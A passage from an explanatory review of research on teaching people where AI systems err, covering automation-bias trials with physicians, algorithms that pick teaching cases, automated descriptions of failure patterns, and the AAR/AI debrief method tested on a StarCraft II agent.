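More "high sensitivity" patients recovered, but only because more of them received the medicine. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would think the labels were right. Only about three "high sensitivity" patients were untreated, too few to show what happens without the medicine. The physicians' rating for this group was almost the same as the 70 percent recovery rate among treated patients, as if they had not subtracted anything for patients who would have recovered anyway. In the other group, they saw many more untreated patients, and their average rating was nearly correct.

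Vinas and colleagues similarly explain that people use a treatment where they expect it to work, which biases what they see. In a second experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the medicine had no effect.

A learning phase can avoid this problem by taking the choice away. The hospital could show doctors equal numbers of treated and untreated patients under each label and let them compare the results. The doctor with the readmission program needs this practice because ordinary use doesn't show whether a patient stayed well because of the extra care. The problem is smaller for a radiologist, since a nodule is malignant or benign whatever they decide, but somebody still has to follow up the patients whose nodules the radiologist dismissed.

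### Practicing on failures

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, recommends that residents and their teachers go through cases in which an AI system disagreed with expert readings. They would discuss whether to accept or override the system and record their reasons in a log that teachers can assess. The review does not report a test of this proposal.

Disagreements between the system and an expert are easy to collect, but not all of them are system failures. Sometimes the system is right and the expert is wrong, and a good set of practice cases should include some of these so that residents don't learn to side with the expert every time. A set of disagreements also leaves out cases in which the system and the expert made the same mistake. A hospital would need biopsy results or later scans to find those.

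Training on a particular tool may not teach users when it is likely to be wrong. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a 2025 study at a Swedish hospital, a radiologist said that all users should learn what the system is, what it is for and why it exists. Another participant wanted someone to present the application and show "what buttons to press". Users need to know these things, but they could learn all of them without learning when to expect errors.

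### Training physicians to use language models

Other training covers AI in general. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences have run several trials with physicians in Pakistan who had completed courses on language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

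About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose model recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the errors affected scores only in those three, the gap on those cases was about 23 points.

Twenty hours of training did not protect physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but we can't tell from the trial because every participant had taken the course. Planted errors are also an odd test of a physician's mental model of GPT-4o, because the researchers chose where the errors went. Even a physician who had learned exactly where GPT-4o tends to fail would have had no special reason to suspect these recommendations, and could catch the errors only by checking the advice against their own medical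 knowledge.

Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), gave GPT-4o to some of its 58 physicians. Those with the model scored 71.4 percent, and those without it scored 42.6 percent. As before, all the physicians had received training, so the difference shows the value of the model, not the course. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have rejected or failed to use some of its good advice.

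Physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases, according to LUMS. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. They begin to show a pattern in the model's failures. A later course could have physicians practice on such cases, which would teach them more about the model than a general reminder to evaluate its answers.

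A larger study also makes it hard to separate the effect of training from that of access to the model. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. The average score rose from 56.9 to 77.6 percent. But the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and no group used GPT-4 without taking the course, so access to the model could explain the whole improvement. The participants were probably also unusually motivated, since only about a fifth of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the course and both tests.

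Physicians trained to use AI can still benefit from help when they make a decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly range from about 1 to 14 points.

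The traffic light partly replaces a mental model, because it shows physicians which recommendations to doubt even if they don't know where the system usually fails. But it cannot flag a mistake that the other three models would also make.

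## Choosing the cases and rules that teach a system's failures

A traffic-light indicator beside each recommendation helps doctors only while it is displayed. To learn for themselves where a system fails, they need practice cases that include its failures, and they encounter these slowly when cases are chosen at random.

Suppose a doctor needs three examples of an error to see what they have in common. The table shows how many random cases that takes.

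| Share of cases with this error | Cases needed on average | Cases needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 52 |
| 5% | 60 | 105 |
| 1% | 300 | 531 |

Reviewing 531 cases at two minutes each takes almost 18 hours. A teacher who knew the pattern in the failures could show three failures and three similar successes in 12 minutes. But someone has to find that pattern first, and researchers have tried to automate the search.

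### A model of the learner

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose teaching cases by predicting what a person will learn from each one. They treat the person's mental model as a rule for when to use the system's answer and when to rely on oneself.

Their imaginary learner starts with a habit, such as using the system whenever they feel unsure. The learner then works through some teaching cases and remembers whether using the system was right in each. When a new case resembles any of these, the learner does what was right in them, giving more weight to the closest matches. Otherwise, the learner follows the original habit.

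In symbols, K(z, zᵢ) is the similarity between a new case z and teaching case zᵢ, and γᵢ is how similar they must be for the lesson to apply. The relevant lessons are

B(z) = all teaching cases i for which K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ.

The learner takes a weighted vote of the lessons in B(z), or follows the habit, g₀(z), if B(z) is empty.

The threshold γᵢ defines a region around each teaching case. A radiologist who has seen a program miss a nodule beside a blood vessel might apply the lesson to every nodule that touches a vessel, or to every nodule in that part of the lung. The rule is overfitted if the region is too small and overgeneralized if it is too large.

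Mozannar and colleagues assume that practice cases change the learner's beliefs about the system but not the learner's skill at the task. This is reasonable for an experienced radiologist, but less so for a trainee, who may also learn some radiology from the cases.

### Picking the cases one at a time

The selection starts from a set of old cases with known answers. For each case, the right decision is to use the system if it is at least as likely as the person to be correct. An algorithm then builds the set of lessons step by step:

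1. It counts the mistakes the learner would make by following the old habit on every case.
2. For each case, and each possible region around it, it works out how many of those mistakes the lesson would prevent.
3. It adds the case and region that would prevent the most.
4. It repeats the search, counting only the mistakes that remain.

This is called greedy selection because it takes the largest gain available at each step. For example, lesson A might prevent 30 mistakes, lesson B 25 and lesson C 15. If A also prevents 20 of B's 25, B adds only 5 once the learner knows A, so the algorithm picks A and then C.

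In the strictest version, every case in a region must call for the same decision. Mozannar and colleagues prove that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. If the old habit leads to 120 mistakes and the best ten lessons would reduce that to 40, ten greedy lessons leave at most 69. The proof covers only learners who, like the imaginary learner, apply each lesson to exactly the intended region.

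In one set of tests on simulated learners, the algorithm worked much better when it had data on where the learner made errors, but data on the learner's habits helped little. Learners with no lessons fell 16.7 percentage points short of the accuracy they could have reached by always choosing correctly between themselves and the system. Thirty lessons cut the shortfall to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information, to 6.9 without data on the learner's habits, and to 13.5 without data on where the learner made errors. A hospital using this method would therefore need to record how both its own radiologists and the program perform on the old cases.

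### What fifty crowd workers wrote down

In each lesson, the learner first answers a question or hands it to the system. They then see the correct answer, the system's answer, and whether handing the question over was the right decision. Next, they see two more cases, one just inside the edge of the region and one just outside, along with a list of words typical of the region. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, which they can consult later.

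Mozannar and colleagues tried this with 150 US crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers had first examined a real question-answering model, but its errors formed only a few small regions, and they could find no common theme in one group of questions with a raised error rate. So they simulated a system that was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, such as always wrong about plants. Few real systems have errors that follow such a simple pattern.

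Fifty workers went through nine lessons. Another 50 saw 18 cases in which software called LIME highlighted the words that mattered most to the system's answer, but they did not see the contrasting cases or the word lists. Both groups then took a 15-question test. They could not see the system's answer when deciding whether to hand it a question. The last 50 workers had no lessons but could see the system's answer before deciding.

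The researchers read the rules that the first group had written and sorted the workers by the quality of their rules.

| Rules | Workers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25 | "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." |
| Too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question | 14 | "The AI isn't good at comparing media release dates" |
| Irrelevant | 11 | "AI omitted important terms" |

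Only 14 of the 50 workers in the LIME group wrote accurate rules, so the contrasting cases and word lists seem to have helped the first group. But that group also had strong hints. The word list for the plant lesson included "shrubs", "plants" and "flower", and the instructions gave a sample rule about politics. Even with these hints, half the workers in the group failed to write accurate rules.

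In the taught group, workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the others. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Accurate rules may have caused the difference, but careful workers would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Overall, the taught group scored 58.2, about the same as the untaught workers who could see the system's answers (57.6).

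Even workers with accurate rules, which stayed on the screen the whole time, were poor at deciding which questions to hand over to the system. The system scored 53.4 on average on the questions they handed over, and would have scored about 47 on questions chosen at random. Mozannar told MIT News that people did not always follow their own rules and that the team wanted to find out why. One possible reason is that a worker who cannot answer a question loses nothing by handing it over, even on a topic where the system is bad.

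### Letting a language model write the rules

Because so many workers had trouble describing the regions, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to describe them. Its method, IntegrAI, starts with records of how people do a task alone and when they choose to use the system. A program represents each case as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar cases, and then searches for regions where people tend to make the wrong choice about using the system. A region must be neither too small nor too large, most of its cases must call for the same choice, and teaching people about it must prevent enough mistakes to be worthwhile.

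The language model describes a region from the captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The program then looks for two counterexamples: a case outside the region that fits the description well and a case inside that fits it badly. The language model uses these to revise the description, and the process repeats.

One region, for example, consisted of photographs of highways at night with no cars. The first description covered the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because captions mention only cars that are present. The program then found a photograph from outside the region, showing a city street at night with many cars. Two revisions later, the description specified a "clear and uncongested highway".

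People learn the regions through practice. They judge a case, find out whether they and the system were right, and then see the description, further examples, and how accurate people and the system are in that region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Crowd workers from Prolific tested the method on two tasks. In one, they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 also explained each answer in one sentence. Everybody who used a system, with or without lessons, received a card with basic facts about it. Some also saw recommendations on whether to use the system's answer in individual cases.

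| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the system | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points but made no real difference on exam questions. People who had the lessons did no better when they also saw recommendations.

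Oddly, the descriptions were much clearer for the exam questions, where the lessons failed, than for the photographs. The exam descriptions named recognizable subjects such as sociology, marketing, and US politics and history. The photograph descriptions were almost interchangeable. One region's description was "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits most photographs of roads. It is hard to see how anyone could have used this to decide when to trust the system.

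The improvement on traffic lights may have come mostly from practice with feedback. Another group practiced on cases chosen by a different algorithm and found out whether they and the system were right, but saw no descriptions. This group scored 80.4 percent, and the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be chance. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless argue that familiarity with the task cannot explain their result, because only their own lessons produced a statistically significant gain.

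On the exam questions, people had less to gain from knowing where GPT-3.5 was weak. They answered only 53 percent correctly on their own, so many could not have done better than GPT-3.5 even in a subject where it did badly. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people already had a sign of when to be careful.

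### Descriptions shown beside the case

If the system displayed a rule at the right moment, people would not have to remember it or work out whether it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using "behavior descriptions", statements of how a system performs on a particular group of cases. They recommend keeping the descriptions simple, limiting them to common or serious problems, and making sure people can act on them.

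Three experiments involved a total of 225 US Mechanical Turk workers. In each experiment, each worker labeled 30 items alone, with help from a simulated AI system, or with the same help plus descriptions. The system was right on 95 percent of ordinary items but did badly on two groups of five items each.

| Task | Right 40% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
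| Labeling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Naming birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker |

Workers who had both the system and the descriptions were more accurate than those who worked alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. On satellite images there was no significant difference, since workers were already right about 90 percent of the time without help. But workers who had both were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than workers who had only the system. With about 25 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit from the descriptions.

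The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers. Workers who had the system without descriptions did worse on these birds than workers with no system at all, because they accepted its mistakes. Workers who read that the system often confused the two species avoided this. They could tell the birds apart by looking, and they knew from the description which other answer to consider.

Descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on the two weak groups of reviews. Yet workers could have chosen the opposite of the system's answer, as the students could with an adviser that was always wrong. On reviews with many exclamation marks, that strategy would have been right 80 percent of the time. The workers apparently did not infer this, so a description that told them to choose the opposite might have worked better.

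Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that descriptions encouraged people to rely on the system when no description appeared. This makes sense, because warning people about some cases implies that the others are safe. Such reliance would be dangerous if the hospital's list of known failures were incomplete.

Developers who know about a failure could also try to fix it, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that this may require a lot of new data, and that fixing one problem in a neural network can create others. Descriptions can help people work with the system in the meantime.

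The workers had little expertise in any of the three tasks, and Cabrera and colleagues expect professionals might notice failures more often or pay less attention to descriptions. The woodpecker result suggests that a description is most useful to someone who would otherwise trust the system but can find the right answer once warned. A busy radiologist often fits that profile better than a crowd worker does.

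### Which failures are worth teaching

The disappointing result on exam questions prompted Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, to look for the step that had gone wrong. They divide the process into four stages:

1. Choose a model and a set of questions, and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
2. Use an automated method to find and describe failure patterns, meaning groups of questions on which the model often errs.
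3. Turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and teach them.
4. Test whether the teaching worked.

They use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A pattern matches 90 of the questions, and the model got 40 of those wrong and 50 right. The pattern's coverage is 40/200, or 0.20, and its error ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. The model is wrong on 44 percent of these questions, compared with 20 percent overall.

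A useful pattern needs a reasonably high coverage and error ratio. The pattern "all questions" has a coverage of 1 but an error ratio of only 0.25, and it doesn't help people know when to be careful. A pattern that describes a single wrong answer has an infinite error ratio but a coverage of 0.005, so it would rarely be useful. Stringham and colleagues do not set one threshold for every purpose, but they note that in medical diagnosis, an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may be high enough to justify a warning.

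The example also shows why good teaching may do little for team accuracy. Suppose a person learns the pattern perfectly and answers all 90 questions without the model. If they are right 70 percent of the time, they get 63 right, compared with the model's 50, which raises accuracy over the full set from 80 to 81.3 percent. If they are right 53 percent of the time, like the people who answered exam questions alone, they get about 48 right and would have done slightly better by trusting the model. Stringham and colleagues instead tested whether people could predict the model's failures, and found that they did this better after teaching.

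### Finding the patterns automatically

To check whether teachable patterns exist, Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by labels people had already given them. They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time.

GPT-3.5 passed this threshold in all five MMLU mathematics subjects they examined, so the simplest lesson would have been not to use it for mathematics. It also passed the threshold in two health subjects, which accounted for 37 percent of its errors on health questions. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labeled by the skill they require, five such groups accounted for 38 percent of GPT-3.5's errors.

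Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automated methods could rediscover these groups from the questions alone. The direct method prompts a language model with all the wrong answers to identify what they have in common. D5 prompts a language model to describe how the wrong answers differ from the right ones. IntegrAI and mapper graphs cluster similar questions, then use a language model to describe each cluster.

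Another language model compared the descriptions with the known patterns and scored the best match for each pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A human judge's scores for the direct method agreed closely with the model's. The table shows the average scores when the methods received only the questions, without the models' written reasoning.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
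|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school mathematics | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school mathematics | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
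| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues consider a score of 4 good enough for teaching, while descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Only two of the averages in the table reach 4. The direct method is the simplest but did best overall. Also giving the methods the models' written reasoning produced mixed results.

A poor description of a failure pattern can teach students to distrust the model on the wrong problems. One known pattern involved multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description of it that scored 4 mentioned "a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division", while one that scored 2 emphasized addition and subtraction.

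The scores also leave out false alarms. A method could describe every known pattern well and still produce other descriptions that match no real weakness. The researchers also gave some methods the number of patterns to find, which nobody would know in practice.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that the lessons on exam questions may have failed because IntegrAI's descriptions were inaccurate, but the evidence for this is indirect. IntegrAI's original purpose was to find cases where people should change how they use a system, which are not always the cases where the system errs most. Its descriptions of the exam questions were also fairly clear. It seems at least as likely that the lessons failed because people couldn't answer the questions themselves.

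### When errors become rarer

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Even among these older models, the better one had fewer patterns of error to teach. On the same school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold and GPT-4o had one. A user of GPT-4o would have had one rule to remember, but it would have covered only 11 percent of the model's errors.

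Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the threshold. A model that is wrong on 2 percent of questions overall and 10 percent of one type has a clear weak spot, but its error ratio for that type is only 0.11. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that finding an accurate model's rare failures may require a lower threshold.

It also requires many more questions. In the earlier example, the model got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a pattern with a coverage of 0.20 contained 40 errors. If a better model gets only 20 wrong, a pattern with the same coverage contains four errors, very few for a person or a program to generalize from. Collecting 40 would take 10,000 questions with known answers. A hospital may have that many old scans, but it would also need to know which patients turned out to have cancer.

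## Debriefs after the system has acted

Experts who work with a system that seldom errs see few failures and need to learn as much as possible from each one. A debrief gives them time to do this. Researchers have adapted the US Army's after-action review, a kind of debrief, to help people find flaws in an AI system's reasoning.

### How the Army replaced the critique

Until the 1970s, human umpires decided the outcome of the Army's practice battles. They judged an assault by factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the troops on their performance. According to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), these critiques were based largely on opinion and were often negative, so soldiers resented them.

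Researchers at the Army Research Institute developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s. They drew on the military historian S. L. A. Marshall's group interviews with soldiers right after battles in the Second World War, and they also had better records of practice battles. In one new training system, soldiers wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. A soldier "shot" an opponent by reading the number through the telescope, firing a blank and reporting the number to a controller.

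In an after-action review, the soldiers who took part discuss what happened, why it happened and how to do better. The leader asks open questions and lets them draw the conclusions. Morrison and Meliza give the example of a tank platoon that fails to cover another, which the enemy then destroys on open ground. The soldiers establish that the plan required the first platoon to be in position to fire, discover that it arrived late, and choose a better way to coordinate firing with movement. An umpire might have told them only that they had failed to provide cover.

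*The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) divides the review into four parts. Soldiers go over what should have happened, establish what did happen, decide what went right or wrong, and work out what to do differently next time. They judge their performance against the commander's intent and written standards for each task. A battalion's review may take two hours, but a squad leader can hold a quick one in the field, using pinecones to represent the soldiers. The Army still uses the method and announced a new manual for it in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (U.S. Army, 2025).

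### Evidence from people reviewing people

Other professions also use after-action reviews. Pilots, for example, discuss a simulator flight with their instructor. A 2021 meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur combined the results of 61 studies of these reviews. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, describe the overall effect as moderate.

QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the findings for child welfare agencies, reports that reviews improved knowledge, attitudes, teamwork and performance. They were particularly effective when people had an objective record of the event, such as a video. The amount of structure in a review made no difference.

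ACU's *Debriefing*, a teaching guide from Australian Catholic University, rates the quality of Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis fairly low because they did not analyze how much results varied between studies and their checks for unpublished negative results were mixed. The guide gives a somewhat higher rating to Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's earlier meta-analysis of 31 studies, whose results also favor debriefs. ACU reports that debriefs work equally well whether experts or learners lead them, but QIC-WD reports that reviews of an individual's performance work better with an expert in charge.

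Most of the rigorous studies of debriefs took place in training and measured how well people learned to do their own jobs. A radiologist who debriefs a program's mistake is instead trying to learn how the program behaves. The radiologist can't ask the program to explain the mistake, as a tank commander can ask a platoon why it was late, and deciding to do better next time won't change the program.

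### Adapting the review to AI

Researchers at Oregon State University named their version AAR/AI, short for "after-action review for AI". They designed it to help experts in a subject decide when to rely on a system that makes a series of decisions, as in a game or in driving. They started from a version for medical simulations whose seven steps spell DEBRIEF.

| Medical debrief | AAR/AI |
|---|---|
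| Define the rules | 1. A facilitator explains the review and the situation |
| Explain the objectives | 2. The facilitator explains what the system is trying to achieve |
| Benchmark performance | No separate step |
| Review what was supposed to happen | 3. The expert says what should happen next |
| Identify what happened | 4. The expert describes what the system did |
| Examine why | 5. The expert explains why, first without and then with an explanation from the system |
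| Formalize learning | 6. The expert decides whether to let the system make such decisions, and what to change |
| | 7. The expert draws conclusions from all the decisions |

The expert repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. In an Army after-action review, a group discusses its own performance, whereas AAR/AI is for one person assessing a machine.

Soldiers compare what they did with written standards, but the expert has only their own expectations to compare with what the system did, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the two differ, the system may have made a mistake, or the expert may have misunderstood the system or the situation. The review shows the difference, but someone still has to find out which explanation is correct.

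### One decision, step by step

The Oregon researchers tested AAR/AI with a game they built in *StarCraft II*. Two AI players each defend one base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. In each round, they buy buildings that produce troops, which march toward the enemy base and fight on their own. Each of the three troop types is strong against one of the others. An AI player wins by destroying either enemy base within 40 rounds. If all the bases survive, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

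The AI player under review, called the agent, chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. It considers many possible purchases and the enemy's likely replies, forecasts the resulting battlefields, and estimates its chance of winning. Its explanation is a diagram of some of these forecasts.

In the following example, the person's answers are invented, but the flaw is one that the researchers later used in an experiment.

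1. The facilitator explains the game and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains that the agent is trying to destroy an enemy base.
3. The game pauses. The person expects the agent to buy troops for the bottom lane, where the enemy's base looks weak.
4. The game resumes, and the agent buys troops for the top lane.
5. The person guesses that the agent considers the bottom lane already won. They then look at the diagram. In one line of forecasts, the enemy's bottom base is badly damaged after one round but healthier after two. Bases in this game cannot heal.
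6. The person labels the problem "base heals" and says that the agent should never forecast an increase in a base's health. They decide not to rely on the agent when a base is close to destruction.
7. After reviewing several decisions, the person checks whether the same problem came up again and whether the rule from step 6 was too broad.

The rule in step 6 is only a hypothesis. The agent makes many forecasts that it doesn't act on, so an impossible forecast may not have affected the purchase. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a failure, which is a bad decision, from a fault, which is the flawed reasoning that may lead to one. An expert who finds a fault has a reason to suspect certain decisions, but doesn't yet know which ones will be wrong.

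### What the first participants said

In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues tried the method with 11 students who knew this type of game but had never taken an AI class. The students reviewed every third decision in a game and wrote anything good, bad or interesting on index cards. The session lasted up to two hours, including about 50 minutes for the reviews.

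Many of the students said the questions helped them keep their thinking organized or know what to pay attention to. One said the review didn't help, because someone with experience of such games could already understand the agent.

Mai and colleagues also classified the students' remarks on a scale of learning that runs from remembering facts to creating new ideas. All 11 students reached the second-highest level, evaluation, at least once. But a remark could count as evaluation if the student judged a decision and gave reasons, so this result doesn't show that the judgments were right.

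Several students read too much into the diagram and were sure they had identified the agent's long-term plan. One said the agent had been following "a whole game plan from the beginning". The diagram could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

Dodge and colleagues report a second study, in which 22 students all used AAR/AI. Half saw forecasts of how the game would develop, and the other half saw only the agent's possible purchases and its estimated chance of winning with each. The students with forecasts made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Those with forecasts could also check them against what happened next, and one noticed, for example, that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines. Students without forecasts mostly questioned the agent's strategy, such as why it had left money unspent.

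A review seems to need an explanation specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. But many students made little use of the diagram they had. Of the 21 whose screen recordings survived, ten only moved around it or zoomed in, and never opened its further options.

### Sixty-five players and ten faults

Everyone in these early studies used AAR/AI, so nobody could tell whether it worked better than an explanation alone. Khanna and colleagues tested this with 65 people, about two-thirds of them students, who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. The researchers used a coin flip to assign 33 participants to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group.

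The researchers had to run the sessions over the internet because of the pandemic. They checked participants' attention with short quizzes and watched their progress on a live display, as Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues describe in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*.

After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, participants watched a replay of a game that they knew the agent would lose. The game paused at two decisions. At each one, participants predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it did, and looked for problems in its explanation. Both groups saw the same explanation, which contained five faults at each decision. The researchers did not define what counted as a problem and told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

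The comparison group said what the agent had done, then marked and described any problems they found. The AAR/AI group also said why they thought the agent had done it and what they would change. They answered similar questions about each problem they marked, and could label it.

Participants earned one point for marking the right place and another for describing the fault correctly, with half a point for a partly correct description. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned. Precision is the number of points they earned per report.

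| Average per participant | AAR/AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The AAR/AI group did better on all three measures. The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The AAR/AI group reported about twice as many problems, which would have roughly doubled its recall even if its reports had been no better. Its reports were also somewhat better, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Precision understates the quality of the reports, because someone who reported the same fault three times got credit for it only once.

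### Three times or six times?

Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI participants were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault. This is easy to misread, because the figure behind it, 5.889, is an odds ratio. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose 40 percent of one group and 10 percent of another find a fault. The first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is 6, because the first group's odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the other group's are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

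Mean recall is easier to interpret than the odds ratio. It was 0.233 for the AAR/AI group and 0.080 for the other group, so the AAR/AI group earned about three times as many points. The two measures differ slightly, because recall gives credit for a partly correct answer, while the odds ratio depends on how many people found each fault. A threefold improvement is large, but it is half what many readers would infer from the phrase "six times as likely".

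### What else could explain the difference

Besides the review questions, the groups differed in how they could move through the explanation diagram. The diagram had several rows, each showing a possible purchase and what might follow. AAR/AI participants had to finish one row before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely. Having to search each row in turn makes people less likely to skip part of the diagram, whether or not they are also asked why the agent acted.

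The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. They presumably spent some of the extra time answering the additional questions, but it also gave them longer to notice faults. They did not report a significantly greater workload, although 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the workload questionnaire.

The experiment shows that the whole package helped, but not which part did. To test the effect of the questions alone, researchers could make both groups finish each row, give both the same time and option to label problems, and ask only one group why the agent acted and what it should change. One reason to try this is that less structured reviews also worked in the meta-analysis of ordinary debriefs.

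The faults were easier to see than the agent's natural ones. All ten were based on mistakes the agent had made, but people in trial runs rarely found the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine. In one, the agent expected 21 marines in a lane where its buildings could have produced only four. Judging by the paper's numbering, the fault they left unexaggerated was the one that nobody in the comparison group found. Exaggeration affected both groups equally, so the comparison is still fair, but people would probably find fewer faults in an unaltered system.

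Even with these exaggerated faults, both groups scored low. A recall of 0.233 is equivalent to fully finding and describing about 2.3 of the ten faults, and 0.080 to less than one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that two hours was not long enough. Participants also never learned whether the problems they reported were real. A hospital debrief could tell radiologists this once the patients' outcomes were known, and they could then correct their mistaken conclusions.

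Participants also had no sound decisions to examine. They looked for problems in a losing game, at two moments the researchers had chosen because they contained faults. In this respect the task was more like the old critique than the Army's review, in which soldiers also discuss what went well.

### Why a debrief might help

Predictions cannot explain why the AAR/AI group did better, because both groups in the experiment made them. The Oregon researchers asked for predictions partly to stop people from passively going along with the agent. Predicting makes people commit to an expectation, much as the Dutch radiologists did by answering before they saw the system's findings.

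The questions about why the agent acted may have helped by prompting self-explanation, the practice of explaining new material to oneself while learning it. Khanna and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and others in which learners who relied more heavily on examples did worse. Chi and her colleagues attributed this to the learners' failure to explain the examples to themselves. Someone who only looks at the agent's forecasts may accept a base that heals, but trying to explain how it healed will show them that it couldn't have.

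Self-explanation can also leave people confident in a wrong explanation. Mai and colleagues quote a student who thought the agent was saving money to buy the most powerful troops later. They present this as a good sign because the student was generating an explanation, but it may be another case of crediting the agent with a long-term plan it didn't have. A debrief therefore needs some way to test people's explanations, such as a record of the system's forecasts or a new case in which the explanation leads to a different prediction.

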